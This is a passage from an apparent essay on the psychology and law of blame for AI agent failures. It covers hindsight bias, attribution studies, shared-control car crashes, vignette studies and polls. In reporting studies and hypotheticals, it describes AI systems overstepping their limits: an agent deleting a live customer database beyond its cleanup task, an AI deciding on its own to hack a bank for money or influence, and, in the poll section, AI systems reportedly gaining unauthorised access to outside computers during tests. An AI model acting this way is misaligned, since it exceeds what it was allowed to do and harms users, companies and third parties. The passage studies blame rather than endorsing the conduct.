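Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that the setting could account for part of the gap, because a trial, unlike a planning meeting, encourages people to look for someone to blame. They add that the planners may have been too optimistic, since people may underestimate dangers that haven't yet caused harm. The gap therefore shows that people judge a precaution differently before and after a disaster, but not which judgment is more accurate.

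The city resembles a vendor more than a user, because it is an organisation that left out a safeguard. Kamin and Rachlinski expect that if courts judge this way, potential defendants will spend more on precautions than is worthwhile. Hindsight could therefore strengthen a vendor's safety incentive, if people are judging the vendor.

### An engineer and a broad access token

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to clear old files from a test system. The agent needs an access token, which works like a password and can carry broad or narrow permissions. The engineer gives it a broad token that also opens the live customer database, because creating a narrow one would take two hours of work worth $200. The agent deletes the live database, and the company loses $100,000.

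A fair judge would ask what the engineer knew that morning or could easily have found out, including whether the documentation made clear what the token could do, whether the agent had strayed from its task before, and whether the vendor had warned customers about broad tokens. Suppose the answers would have led a sensible person to think the agent 90% likely to be careful and 10% likely to be careless. A careful agent destroys live data in one such job in 10,000, and a careless one in one job in 100. The overall chance of a deletion is then 0.109%, and the expected loss is $109. That is less than the $200 of work the engineer saved, so the engineer was not negligent by Hand's formula.

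The deletion is good evidence about the agent, because a careless agent is a hundred times likelier to cause one.

| | Before the job | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent is careless | 10% | 92% |
| Chance of a deletion in another such job | 0.109% | 0.92% |
| Expected loss from another such job | $109 | $918 |

The next engineer should therefore spend the $200. But the deletion is no evidence of what the first engineer had reason to believe. In the later essay *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff distinguishes the bias from what people can learn from knowing an outcome. The essay cites Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor, which described how people blamed the naval commander there for missing signals that had been hard to distinguish from noise before the attack.

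People show hindsight bias when the right-hand column affects how they judge the original decision. In Fischhoff's first experiment, students who were told that an outcome had happened gave it roughly twice the odds that other students did. Doubling the odds in our example raises the expected loss to about $218, so the engineer seems negligent for not spending $200. This calculation is only an illustration, because Fischhoff's outcomes were far more likely to begin with.

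The same shift makes the vendor look worse. Suppose 10,000 customers each give the agent one such job, and the vendor could have prevented these deletions with a safeguard costing $1.5 million. The expected loss beforehand was $1.09 million, so leaving the safeguard out was defensible. If hindsight doubles the perceived odds, the expected loss seems to have been about $2.18 million, which is more than the safeguard's cost, and the vendor seems obviously wrong to have left it out. Hindsight therefore increases blame for both the engineer's permission and the vendor's omission, and nothing in the bias itself favours either party.

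Different costs would lead to different verdicts even without hindsight. The engineer should have made a narrow token if doing so would have taken half an hour, worth $50, and the vendor should have built the safeguard if it would have cost $200,000. The vendor could have run the agent thousands of times on copies of databases to test whether it was careless, which no single customer could reasonably do. A fair judge might therefore expect more foresight from the vendor than from the engineer.

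### Why the user may stand out

Other habits of judgment could lead people to blame the user more. One is the fundamental attribution error, Lee Ross's 1977 name for the tendency to explain what people do by their character and overlook their situation. In Jones and Harris's 1967 experiment, American students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimated the writers' real support for him on a scale from 10 to 70. The average estimates were 59.6 for writers of favourable essays and 17.4 for writers of hostile ones when the students believed that the writers had chosen their side. The gap narrowed but remained when the students knew that the writers had had no choice, with averages of 44.1 and 22.9.

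The vendor's product makes up a large part of the engineer's situation. If the product requests broad permissions by default, or its setup page makes narrow tokens tedious to create, many ordinary engineers will use a broad token. A reader who concludes only that this engineer is careless overlooks the vendor's contribution.

Research on accidents only partly supports this account. In *Influence of the Fundamental Attribution Error on Perceptions of Blame and Negligence*, 360 people imagined a car accident with either themselves or a stranger driving, in good or bad circumstances. Bad circumstances changed how much they blamed the situation only when they imagined themselves driving, as Ross's theory predicts. But neither the circumstances nor the driver's identity significantly changed how much they blamed the driver's character. Differences in how inclined participants were to ignore circumstances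 also helped explain their judgments, including in a mock trial with 212 participants.

People also tend to blame whoever acted last. In a story from Miller and Gunasegaram's 1990 study, two people win money only if their coin tosses match. The first tosses heads, and then the second tosses tails. Most participants expected the second person to feel guiltier and to get the blame, although both tosses were pure chance. In an agent failure, the last human act is usually the user's instruction or approval, while the vendor may have made its design decisions months earlier.

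*Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) argues that observers prefer human causes to environmental ones, partly because it is easier to imagine someone driving carefully than to imagine away a rainstorm. A named engineer is easier to blame than a default setting, even though people chose the setting too. Expertise could turn attention back to the vendor. Three experiments in *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* found that people see someone with relevant knowledge as more of a cause than an ignorant person who did the same thing. Participants could think of more ways the knowledgeable person might have prevented the outcome. Vendors know their agents better than users do, but this helps users only if people think of the vendor.

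### Severe harm and sympathetic observers

Elaine Walster asked students in 1966 about a man whose parked car rolled down a hill. They held him more responsible when the car injured two people than when it hit a tree stump. Walster thought that severe accidents frighten people if they can happen to anyone, so people look for someone whose mistake they could avoid making themselves. The story mentioned that the owner might not have set the handbrake properly, and Alicke's explanation is that readers upset by the injuries may have judged that lapse more harshly.

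Kelly Shaver proposed in 1970 that people assign less blame to someone who resembles them, because they might need the same excuse one day. According to the encyclopedia article *Defensive attribution hypothesis*, Shaver varied how closely the people in a story resembled the reader, and readers assigned less responsibility as the resemblance grew.

These ideas, together known as defensive attribution, could lead programmers who read about the engineer to opposite judgments. Some may blame the engineer, reassuring themselves that they would never use such a broad token. Others may remember using one recently and blame the vendor instead.

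The evidence for Shaver's idea is weaker than the evidence for Walster's. Alicke cites Jerry Burger's 1981 review of 22 studies for the finding that people blame those who cause accidents more when the consequences are severe. In *An Experimental Study of Defensive-Attribution Theory*, Moroi tested both ideas by having 153 undergraduates judge four traffic accidents. Severity affected judgments of the people who caused the accidents but not of the victims, and the main test of Shaver's idea found no support for it. A master's thesis, *Attribution of responsibility for a bad accident*, found no severity effect among 180 participants. But Hill (1975), in *Attribution of Responsibility in a Campus Stabbing Incident*, surveyed people about a real crime and got results compatible with defensive attribution. For agent failures, it seems safer to predict that worse losses will bring more blame than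 to predict which observers will side with the user.

### The culpable control model

Alicke's culpable control model combines many of these findings. In this model, people first judge how much control a person had, based on whether the person chose the action, whether the action caused the harm, and whether the person wanted or foresaw that harm. The engineer chose to hand over the token but did not foresee the deletion, and caused it only in combination with the agent's own behaviour. Someone who weighed these factors calmly might assign moderate blame.

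Alicke argues that people usually react immediately to the harm and the people involved, then interpret the evidence in a way that justifies blaming whoever upset them most. They may accept weaker evidence, exaggerate how much control that person had, or look for more incriminating facts. Alicke calls this blame validation.

Several experiments fit the model. *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992) described a driver who has an accident while speeding home to hide something from his parents. Participants named the driver as the main cause more often if he was hiding cocaine than if he was hiding an anniversary present, although what he was hiding had no effect on how the accident happened. In a later study, participants read about a subway passenger who shot one of four teenagers who had asked him for money, then chose which witnesses' testimony to read. Of those told that the teenagers were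 star athletes collecting for their team, 75% chose more of the prosecution's witnesses, compared with 40% of those told that the teenagers were gang members with a record of robbery.

Another study suggests that the reasons people give for blame can come after the blame itself. In its scenario, a homeowner shot a man upstairs, who turned out to be a violent burglar in one version and his daughter's boyfriend in the other. Participants blamed the homeowner more when the victim was the boyfriend, and they also thought his two beers and bad mood had contributed more to the shooting. But these ratings did not explain the extra blame. Participants seem to have blamed him more because of who had died, and then given more weight to the beers and the mood.

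Under the model, blame should go to whoever arouses the strongest negative feelings, who need not be the user. That might be an engineer who handed over the token to leave early for a party, or a vendor that had just advertised its agent as safer than any engineer. Clear evidence should limit the effect, because it leaves less room for interpretation. Alicke also argues that excuses work better when people hear them early. If a news story opens with the engineer's mistake and mentions the vendor's confusing permissions page near the end, many readers will already have made up their minds.

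### What student samples and short stories can show

Participants in these experiments read versions of the same story that differ in one detail. If their average judgments differ between versions, that detail is probably the reason. A survey about a real agent failure can't isolate the effect of the outcome as well, because everyone already knows the outcome.

Results from students probably apply to other adults too. Kamin and Rachlinski cite research in which students and adults called for jury service showed similar hindsight effects, and Aiyer and colleagues found outcome bias in adults aged 19 to 78. The size of these effects outside the laboratory is harder to estimate, because most participants judged alone and with little at stake, whereas the public argues about failures, hears from the companies involved and often reads only a headline.

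A short written story may also move people less than real losses do. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (Dawtry, Callan and colleagues, 2020) combined a meta-analysis of 55 results with new experiments, and found that people disparage innocent victims more when the suffering has a greater emotional impact. Experiments that use a few bland paragraphs could therefore underestimate how harshly people judge the victim of a shocking failure.

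The most serious limitation of these experiments for understanding agent failures is that most of them asked about only one possible culprit. Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors could decide whether the city was liable, but they had no vendor or user to blame instead. Such results can show that people judge an engineer more harshly when they know about a deletion, but not whether they judge the engineer more harshly than the vendor.

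In *Effect of Blameworthiness and Outcome Severity on Attributions of Responsibility*, Feigenson and colleagues (1997) studied cases in which the law divides fault between an accident's victim and the defendant. Participants tended to assign victims more fault than the facts warranted. An engineer whose own company loses its data is in a similar position, as a victim of the failure who may also be blamed for it.

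## Experiments and surveys on fault shared by people and machines

In studies of automated cars and AI systems, participants read a short story about a harm, known as a vignette, and rate how much each party is to blame. The parties usually include a person and a machine, and sometimes the company behind the machine. These ratings are more direct evidence than the hindsight experiments of whether people who hear about an agent failure will blame the user.

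### When a driver and a car both make a mistake

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and six colleagues asked Americans about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. In most of them, a person and a machine shared control of the car. One was the primary driver, who steered, and the other was the secondary driver, who watched and was supposed to correct any mistake.

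In a car with two drivers, either one can be a person or a machine. In Tesla's Autopilot, the machine drives and a person watches. In Toyota's Guardian, a person drives and the machine can take over in an emergency. For comparison, the researchers included hypothetical cars with two human drivers or two machine drivers, ordinary cars driven by one person, and fully automated cars driven by one machine.

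The stories describe two kinds of crash. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver is on course to avoid the pedestrian, but the secondary driver swerves and kills them. Only the secondary driver makes a mistake. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver heads straight for the pedestrian and the secondary driver does nothing, so both are at fault.

In the first study, 786 people each read about one type of two-driver car in both kinds of crash. They rated each driver from 0 to 100 on blame and on how much that driver caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings. After a bad intervention, the driver who made the mistake scored about 64 points higher than the other driver. Whether that driver was a person or a machine made no reliable difference.

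After a missed intervention, participants gave human drivers blame scores about 17 points higher than those they gave machines. The gap arose because participants blamed a machine less when it shared control with a person. A machine's average score was 68 when the other driver was also a machine, 57.2 when it drove while a person watched, and 53.4 when it watched while a person drove.

The second study had 779 participants, of whom 382 read about shared control. Adding a human supervisor to the story lowered the machine's rating for hitting the pedestrian by about 16 points, from 75.6 for a fully automated car to 59.5 for a machine that a person was watching. Many companies use agents in the same way, with an employee who is supposed to catch the agent's mistakes.

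Three further studies repeated the missed intervention in other forms, and human drivers again scored higher each time.

| Study | People in the analysis | Form of the story | Extra points for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short vignette | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short vignette | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Vignette in which the car must hit either one pedestrian or five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Imitation newspaper article | 10.7 |
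| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Imitation newspaper article | 2.6 |

The size of the gap varies widely. The last study is the best guide to American public opinion because it had the largest and most representative sample and its stories resembled news. Its gap was only 2.6 points out of 100, although 33 of the 40 demographic groups compared showed a gap in the same direction. The tendency to blame drivers more than machines is thus fairly consistent but may be slight.

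### From ratings to juries

Awad and Levine infer that juries would tend to absolve the manufacturer when driver and car have both made mistakes. Manufacturers would then feel too little pressure to improve their designs, and the public might not press for regulation either. Awad and Levine therefore suggest that the federal government may need to set safety standards for these cars, rather than leaving that to the courts. The argument about AI agents is nearly the same, with users in place of drivers.

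The ratings support the first step of that argument less directly than they might, because they combine blame for the car with blame for the company. Participants rated the person and either the car or the company that designed it, and the researchers pooled the car and company ratings as "industry". They report that the car and the company drew similar blame, which suggests that some people who blamed the car may have had its maker in mind.

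In the second study's missed-intervention cases, the machine side averaged about 54 points and the person about 71.5. If a jury divided fault in the same proportion, the machine side would get roughly 43% of it. Based on the representative sample's ratings, it would get roughly 49%.

In the earlier example where vendors and users can both take care, a vendor that bears half the harm spends $2.68 million on safety. It would spend about $2.61 million if it bore 49% and about $2.19 million if it bore 43%. The predicted cut in safety spending is therefore between about 3% and 18%. Real juries may not divide fault in proportion to such ratings, and the effect could be larger if lawyers turned away cases in which the driver looked careless.

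This pattern of blame could also encourage behaviour that has little to do with safety. People put most of the blame on a machine that wrongly overrides a human driver, but less on one that fails to correct the driver's mistake. A manufacturer could respond by making its system step in less often, even if stepping in saves lives overall. Awad and Levine also worry that drivers might prefer cars whose crashes the public blames on the machine, or learn not to correct a machine's mistake so that the machine takes the blame.

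### Drivers who could hardly have avoided the crash

People find it hard to stay alert while supervising a machine that almost always works. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether the public takes this into account when assigning blame. They recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks.

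In every version of the story, a car has driven itself successfully for a long time when it meets a situation it can't handle. It signals the driver to take over immediately, the driver fails to, and the car crashes. In one version the driver has been paying full attention. In the others, the driver has been looking for a podcast, thinking about dinner, reading the news or daydreaming about a holiday.

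Participants rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower than attentive ones for awareness of the situation, and they thought less aware drivers were less able to avoid the crash. But they did not hold drivers who seemed less able to avoid the crash any less responsible for it. They assigned distracted drivers about 10 points more responsibility than attentive ones, and it made no significant difference whether the drivers had chosen to look at a screen or their minds had wandered.

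Participants held the driver far more responsible than anyone else. In a statistical model, responsibility was about 65 points lower for the car than for the driver, and about 56 points lower for the manufacturer. Participants did not assign more responsibility to the car or the manufacturer when the driver seemed less able to act.

Participants' explanations suggest why. Many wrote that drivers had chosen to use a partially automated car and had a duty to supervise it, and some cited the car's manual. Only a few mentioned human limits such as slow reactions. Most participants had little experience of the task they were judging, as 201 of the 250 recruits never or rarely drove a partially automated car.

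The public may therefore judge users by a vendor's own instructions. A vendor can easily add "review every action before you approve it" to an agent's documentation. The bookkeeper who switched off the confirmation prompt would then look negligent for ignoring that instruction, even if few people could have followed it.

Beckers and colleagues asked how "responsible" each party was, choosing this broad word so that participants could consider causes, duties and the law as well as blame. The driver's high rating could partly reflect that watching the road was the driver's job.

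### An AI that hacks bank accounts

The five studies by Carro and Lagnado are closer to agent failures, because the AI in them chooses how to pursue its goal. They recruited nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States. In their stories, a user has access to a powerful AI system that millions of people use, and the system ends up stealing millions of dollars from a bank's accounts. In the first study, participants blamed the AI more than a user who had only asked for money. The table shows average blame ratings, out of 100, from two of the later studies.

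| What happened | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 86.7 | 47.4 | Not in the story |
| User asks for money, and the AI decides to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 | Not in the story |
| User mentions wanting money, and the AI decides to get it and to hack | 49.4 | 73.2 | Not in the story |
| User orders the hack, and the developer had ignored a warning from its tests | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
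| User asks for money, the AI decides to hack, and the developer had skipped tests | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

The user's rating depended mainly on who chose to commit the crime. When the AI made that choice, the user's rating changed little if the AI had also chosen the goal. In the third row, Brown gives no instruction. He tells the system that he has political ambitions and would like funds for a campaign, and the system decides that money would increase its own influence. Participants still gave him a blame rating of 49.4 points, so people may put some blame on almost any user who appears in the story.

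Another of the studies swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown carried out the hack. When the AI told him only to "generate money quickly" and he decided to hack the bank, he scored 93.9 for blame, compared with 73.7 for the AI when it had made the same decision. Brown scored about 87 both when he ordered the AI to carry out the hack and when he followed the AI's order to do it. Participants blamed a person more than an AI for the same conduct, as Awad and Levine's participants did after missed interventions.

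The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to developers. In the version where the user ordered the hack, the developer had found in testing that the system could identify ways to attack banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where the user only asked for money, the developer had skipped tests that experts said could have revealed the problem, and it received more blame than the AI and more than twice as much as the user.

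That user, Brown, had also been careless. He left the system running while he went grocery shopping, although the developer expected users to supervise it continuously. Beckers and colleagues' distracted drivers broke a similar rule and got most of the responsibility, but Brown got the least blame of anyone. One likely reason is that Carro and Lagnado told readers what the developer had done wrong. Beckers and colleagues told readers that the car had reached its limits, but gave them no evidence that its manufacturer had neglected anything.

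If that explanation is right, the public will readily blame vendors when someone finds a fault in how the product was made. People who hear only that an employee approved a deletion have little reason to think about the vendor's tests.

Compared with the stories that left the developer out, these two stories reduced blame for the user only when the user had merely asked for money, from 49.7 to 36.4. They did not reduce blame for the AI.

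The size of this drop is uncertain because the two stories differed in more than the presence of a developer. The story without a developer said that Brown wanted the money for a political campaign, and the story with the developer left this out. In the first study, which mentioned neither the campaign nor the developer, the user scored 45, and the drop from that score is about 9 points rather than 13. Brown's shopping trip may have raised his rating in the story with the developer, in which case the true effect of naming the developer would be larger.

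The story in the final study added no new misconduct, but explained that the AI consisted of a language model, which planned the hack, and a tool, which carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, the tool scored 79.3 for blame, the model 69.9 and the user 28.2. A news report might therefore make an agent's user look better just by describing the agent's parts. The tool's higher score also suggests that product makers could attract more blame than model developers, although the story named two pieces of software and no companies.

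### Why the car and hacking results differ

People blame a driver more than an automated car, but they blame an AI hacker more than its user, probably mainly because different parties do wrong in the two sets of stories. A user who asks for money breaks no rule, but the AI that steals it does. This resembles a bad intervention by a machine, where Awad and Levine also found that the machine got most of the blame. When the user orders the hack and the AI obeys, both do wrong, and people blame the user more, as they blame the driver more after a missed intervention.

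In nearly all of these results, people mainly blame whoever broke a rule or failed in a duty, and when both the person and the machine did, they lean towards blaming the person. Beckers and colleagues' findings fit this pattern too, since the driver ignored a request to take over while the car did roughly what its manual described.

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) supports the first half of this rule. Its three studies, with 628 participants, described people and machines acting independently in driving, medicine and war. Participants blamed those who broke a norm more than those who followed one, and this effect was the same for people and machines. People may therefore draw the extra blame seen in the car studies only when they are in charge of the machine, as the user of an agent usually is.

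An agent that deletes the wrong records can fit either pattern, depending on how someone tells the story. If a headline says that an employee switched off the safety prompt before an AI wiped a database, readers will see two mistakes and may lean towards blaming the employee. If it says that an AI deleted thousands of genuine records when asked to remove duplicates, they will see only the AI's mistake.

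The type of harm probably matters too. Hacking a bank is a deliberate crime, whereas most agent failures more closely resemble a car failing to brake. The car studies may therefore be the better guide to how people judge an agent's mistakes, and the hacking studies to how they judge an agent that knowingly breaks rules. But drivers have licences and familiar duties, while few people have a clear idea of what a careful user of an agent should do, so they may be slower to call that user negligent.

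Companies are more exposed to blame when the story has no human supervisor. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, asked 2,647 people about a collision at a busy intersection in which either a self-driving car or a taxi with a human driver hit the victim's car. Knowing only that, participants blamed the self-driving car slightly more (64.0) than the taxi driver (59.8). The difference disappeared after they read five pieces of evidence about matters such as whether the crash was foreseeable.

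Participants then rated other parties, and here the two versions differed greatly.

| Party | Blame when the car drove itself | Blame when a person drove |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi company | 68.4 | 34.8 |
| Manufacturer | 65.7 | Not asked |
| Programmer | 70.9 | Not asked |
| Driving instructor | Not applicable | 21.1 |
| Victim | 26.3 | 20.9 |

The taxi company, which corresponds to a deployer, received nearly twice as much blame when it replaced a driver with a machine. The manufacturer, which corresponds to a vendor, received three times as much blame as the person who had taught the taxi driver to drive. When companies deploy agents without human supervision, the public may therefore blame the companies rather than the software. If so, a company could keep a supervisor partly to absorb blame, whether or not that person can prevent failures.

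Stojilović and colleagues also found that evidence of an effort to prevent the crash clearly reduced blame for the driver or the car. In each of the fourteen versions that drew the most blame, the driver or car had made no such effort. The study did not vary a company's efforts, but if people judge companies in the same way, a vendor could reduce its blame by taking precautions that the public can see. That incentive would be useful, though it would favour visible precautions over effective ones.

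### Whether blaming one party spares another

Schoenherr and Thomson (2024), in *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?*, found that people do not treat responsibility as a fixed total. In two experiments, university students read about failures of automated systems and rated the responsibility of the operator, the developer and the AI. The three ratings added up to more than 100%. This finding bears on the worry about blaming users, which assumes that blaming them leaves less blame for vendors.

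Schoenherr and Thomson take this as a sign that participants were not wholly rational. A more charitable reading is that if an operator and a developer could each have prevented an accident alone, it makes sense to hold both fully responsible, much as courts do under joint and several liability.

Other results point to some trade-off. In Meier and colleagues' third study, more blame for one party went with less blame for the other, whether that party was a person or a machine. Carro and Lagnado's participants also blamed the vague user less once a negligent developer appeared, although they had no fixed total of blame to divide. The trade-off therefore seems to come from how people think about fault and not just from how researchers ask about it. No experiment here tested the case that matters most for vendors, in which readers learn first about a negligent developer and then about a careless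 user.

Converting the ratings into shares of a fixed total gives a rough idea of how a court might divide fault. In the story where the user only asked for money and the developer had skipped tests, Carro and Lagnado's three ratings add up to about 187. The developer's share of that is 44%, the AI's 37% and the user's 19%. When the user ordered the hack, the developer's share is 36%, the AI's 23% and the user's 41%.

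The developer's own share changes by only 8 percentage points between the two stories. Who answers for the AI matters more. If the developer also had to bear the AI's share, it would have 81% of the fault when the user had only asked for money and 59% when the user had ordered the hack. But Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors, who had to redistribute the AI's fault, often moved part of it to the user or the victim, so a developer can't be sure that it would bear the AI's whole share in either case.

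### Expectations and descriptions of the machine

People's beliefs about a machine before it fails can change whom they blame afterwards. *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?* (Gonzalez, Amo and Smith, 2026) reports a study in which 48 people read a story about an analyst who works with an AI system and produces flawed results. Those who believed more strongly that automation should be perfect blamed the analyst less and the AI more. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI also blamed it more once the error had occurred.

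A vendor that advertises its agent as nearly flawless could therefore attract more blame when the agent fails. This would partly offset the profit from misleading buyers about reliability. But the sample was small, at 48 people, and Gonzalez and colleagues measured beliefs that participants already held, so some other difference between believers and sceptics could explain the result. The researchers also asked about the AI, not the company that sold it.

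Vendors can also influence blame by describing a product as a colleague rather than a tool. In the first study in *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) tested the effect of a label by having 145 people read short accounts of accidents, such as one in which a metal rod being moved along a production line impaled a car worker's shoulder. In half of the accounts each person read, the equipment was called an "autonomous robot", and in the other half a "machine", with no other difference.

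Participants blamed robots 0.29 points more than machines on a seven-point scale. They also saw robots as having more agency, meaning abilities such as self-control and planning, and this statistically accounted for much of the extra blame. A second study with 143 people gave a similar result. In a third, people blamed a military robot more for a civilian's death when the robot was more sophisticated.

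The label did not reduce blame for the people in charge. In the first study, participants blamed the manager responsible for safety just as much when the accident involved a robot. In the third, the robot's sophistication did not affect how much participants blamed the person responsible for its safe use. Blame for the robot was added to blame for people, which fits Schoenherr and Thomson's finding that total responsibility can exceed 100%.

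Earlier research that Carro and Lagnado review is less reassuring. They report that Joo (2024) found that people who see a mind in an AI blame it more and hold the human involved less accountable. They also cite Stuart and Kneer (2021), who found that people blamed a robot less than a person or a corporation for the same decision in a story about farming. A company might therefore escape some blame if the public thinks its robot made the decision.

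None of these findings shows whether humanlike descriptions reduce blame for the vendor. Dawtry and Callan asked about managers responsible for workplace safety, not about the robot's manufacturer. In the study by Stojilović and colleagues, participants blamed the manufacturer heavily, but they rated the self-driving car only 23.4 out of 100 for being humanlike. An agent that chats, apologises and has a first name could produce a different result. A direct test would present the same database deletion with either a humanlike or a non-humanlike description of the agent, and ask people how much they blame its vendor.

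### When people have to work out the cause themselves

The stories in these experiments usually tell readers what each party did, but real users often learn of a failure long after the action that caused it and may not know which of several systems was at fault. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied a simple version of this problem with a naval battle game.

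Each player had up to seven minutes to use five aircraft, divided between attack and defence. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many to send on attack and another how many to keep for defence. Players saw the final score only after a series of decisions. Many of the 26 players whose games the researchers analysed failed to identify the decisions that had led to a bad result. They tended to blame one of the advisers and changed their strategy in ways that had little to do with the real cause.

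If the clinics' staff make similar mistakes, they could cancel the wrong product or demand a fix for the wrong fault, which would put pressure on the vendor without making its agent much safer. The comparison with the game is loose, because Parakh and Feigh inferred much of this from how players changed their strategy, and the advisers could recommend actions but not take them.

### What people tell pollsters

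Polls cover larger and more varied groups than most experiments do, but they usually offer a short list of culprits, and the result can depend on who is listed. In August 2026, after reports that AI systems had gained unauthorised access to the internet and to other organisations' computers during internal tests, YouGov asked the British public who bore the most responsibility for such incidents.

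| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The company that built and deployed the AI system | 56% |
| The individual researchers or engineers | 14% |
| Government or regulatory bodies | 8% |
| The company whose systems the AI breached | 7% |
| Don't know | 14% |

People over 65 were more likely than others to choose the individual researchers or engineers, at 21%. But in every age group, between 55% and 58% chose the company. YouGov's summary of the poll omits the sample size and the full wording of the question.

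The result shows that Britons readily hold an AI company responsible when it is the obvious candidate, but no customer was involved, so we can't tell whether they would blame the vendor over a customer. In an internal test, one company builds the agent, deploys it and gives it its task, so it is the vendor, deployer and user. The engineers in the list are the nearest equivalent to a separate user, and respondents chose the company over them by four to one.

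Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) reports on a March 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, with a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points. Respondents ranked four options in answer to the question "Who bears the most responsibility for harmful political content generated by AI systems?" Only 12% ranked the platform that hosted the content first, while 21% ranked it last.

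A platform that hosts AI-generated content is neither the vendor nor the user of the AI, so this result mainly shows that the public distinguishes between technology companies. People may not blame a company just for being large and having some connection to the harm. That could matter to cloud providers and app stores, which are often only distantly involved when an agent fails.

YouGov also asked what rules should exist, which is more relevant to the pressure on vendors. Among Britons, 64% supported making companies legally liable for damage caused by their AI systems, 61% wanted stricter government regulation of testing, and 42% supported independent audits before deployment. Only 24% favoured industry self-regulation. People can evidently support strict rules for vendors in general even if they would blame an employee for a particular deletion. A law passed because of those views would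 apply to vendors whether or not the public blamed the employee.

None of the experiments measured what happens after people assign fault. Carro and Lagnado, for instance, did not ask whether participants would stop using a negligent developer's products, sue the developer or pay more for a rival's products. No vignette included a real vendor that could read the ratings and decide whether to run the tests next time.

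## What accident investigations show about blaming operators

Participants in the experiments on shared fault had only a few paragraphs of information, while accident investigators have months to examine the wreckage and the machine's records and to talk to the company's staff. If investigators still blame the operator (the pilot, driver or technician running the machine), then more facts about agent failures may do little to shift blame away from users.

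### The person approach and the system approach

*Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article for doctors, contrasts two ways of explaining an accident. The person approach attributes it to a failing, such as carelessness or forgetfulness, in whoever was in direct contact with the patient or the machine. Its remedies are meant to change people, through discipline, retraining, warning posters or more written procedures. Those who take the system approach expect mistakes in any organisation and ask why the defences against them failed.

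Reason pictured these defences as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm occurs when the holes in many slices line up. Some holes are active failures, which are mistakes and rule violations by the people doing the work. Others are latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers, managers and writers of procedures created earlier, sometimes by years. In the invented case of the veterinary clinics, switching off the confirmation prompt was an active failure. The latent conditions included a prompt that had interrupted people two hundred times needlessly, a shared master password and a three-week-old backup.

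Latent conditions are easier to fix in advance than individual mistakes. A vendor can find out before any accident that its customers are switching off the prompt, but nobody can predict exactly which mistake a bookkeeper will make. Reason also argued that the same circumstances lead different people to make mistakes, so if the clinics dismissed the bookkeeper, a more careful successor could still lose the next batch of records.

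Reason argues that the person approach survives partly because blaming an individual is more satisfying than blaming an institution, spares managers and, at least in Britain, is convenient for lawyers. A vendor that responds to a complaint by rewriting the user instructions benefits in much the same way.

### Where the search for causes stops

An accident investigator can always look for an earlier cause. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International points out that every accident involves human error in some sense, because a manager decides what to do, a designer decides how, and an operator does it. The operator acts last and often gets all the blame. *Unreliable numbers* (Thimbleby, Oladimeji and Cairns, 2015) likewise observes that the search for causes has to stop somewhere and typically stops at the operator, whose last choice also looks worse in hindsight.

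Early safety theory encouraged investigators to stop at the operator's error. In the 1930s the safety pioneer Heinrich compared an accident to a row of five falling dominoes. A person's background produces personal faults, these lead to an unsafe act, and the act causes the accident and then the injury. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* (Bracco and Ivaldi, 2023) explains that this image leads people to trace an accident back along a single line and makes workers' unsafe acts a key target for prevention. Managers still use the model. *It's time to step it up* reports that healthcare investigations still tend to look for a departure from normal practice shortly before the event.

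Investigators also sometimes identify a cause but leave it out of the report for political reasons, according to Chemical Processing's *Get To The Root Of Accidents*. Such omissions are more likely when a company investigates itself, as vendors and deployers usually do after an agent failure.

Even the machine's own log can mislead an investigator. Thimbleby and colleagues studied devices on which people type numbers, including calculators and medical equipment. On many of them, pressing the decimal point a second time does nothing, but pressing delete afterwards removes the only decimal point. Suppose a nurse who wants to enter a dose of 1.5 types 1, hits the point twice by accident, presses delete once to correct the slip, and types 5. The device now registers 15. Thimbleby and colleagues warn that a log can record the result of such a failed correction as the operator's instruction. An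 investigator who trusts that log will conclude that the nurse told the device to give ten times the intended dose.

An agent's logs can be equally misleading. The clinics' agent used an administrator's password, so the database's log would show an administrator deleting 9,000 records. A log of approvals would show that the user clicked "yes", but perhaps not whether the prompt had explained what would happen next. To distinguish the user's mistake from a flaw in the product, an investigator needs a record of what was on the screen and what the agent did with the answer, and the vendor decides whether the product keeps one.

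### How often investigators name the crew

The human factors researcher Richard Holden reviewed aviation accident reports in 2009 and found that investigators had named the crew as a main cause in 26 of 27 major accidents. A 1994 study by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *A review of flightcrew-involved, major accidents of U.S. air carriers*, also found that the board had cited the crew's actions or inactions in most fatal airline accidents.

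Holloway and Johnson, in *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, reached a very different conclusion. They took all 114 full accident reports that the NTSB adopted from 1996 to 2004 and split each official statement of causes into separate parts. Each then independently sorted the parts into failures by individuals, failures by organisations, equipment problems and everything else. The table gives a range where their counts differed.

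| Type of accident | Reports | Cite an individual | Cite an organisation | Cite an individual but no organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 30 | 70–73% | 63% | 9 reports |
| Rail | 28 | 61–75% | 82–93% | 3–5 |
| Road | 21 | 76% | 76–81% | 0 |
| Marine | 16 | 56–63% | 88–94% | 2–3 |
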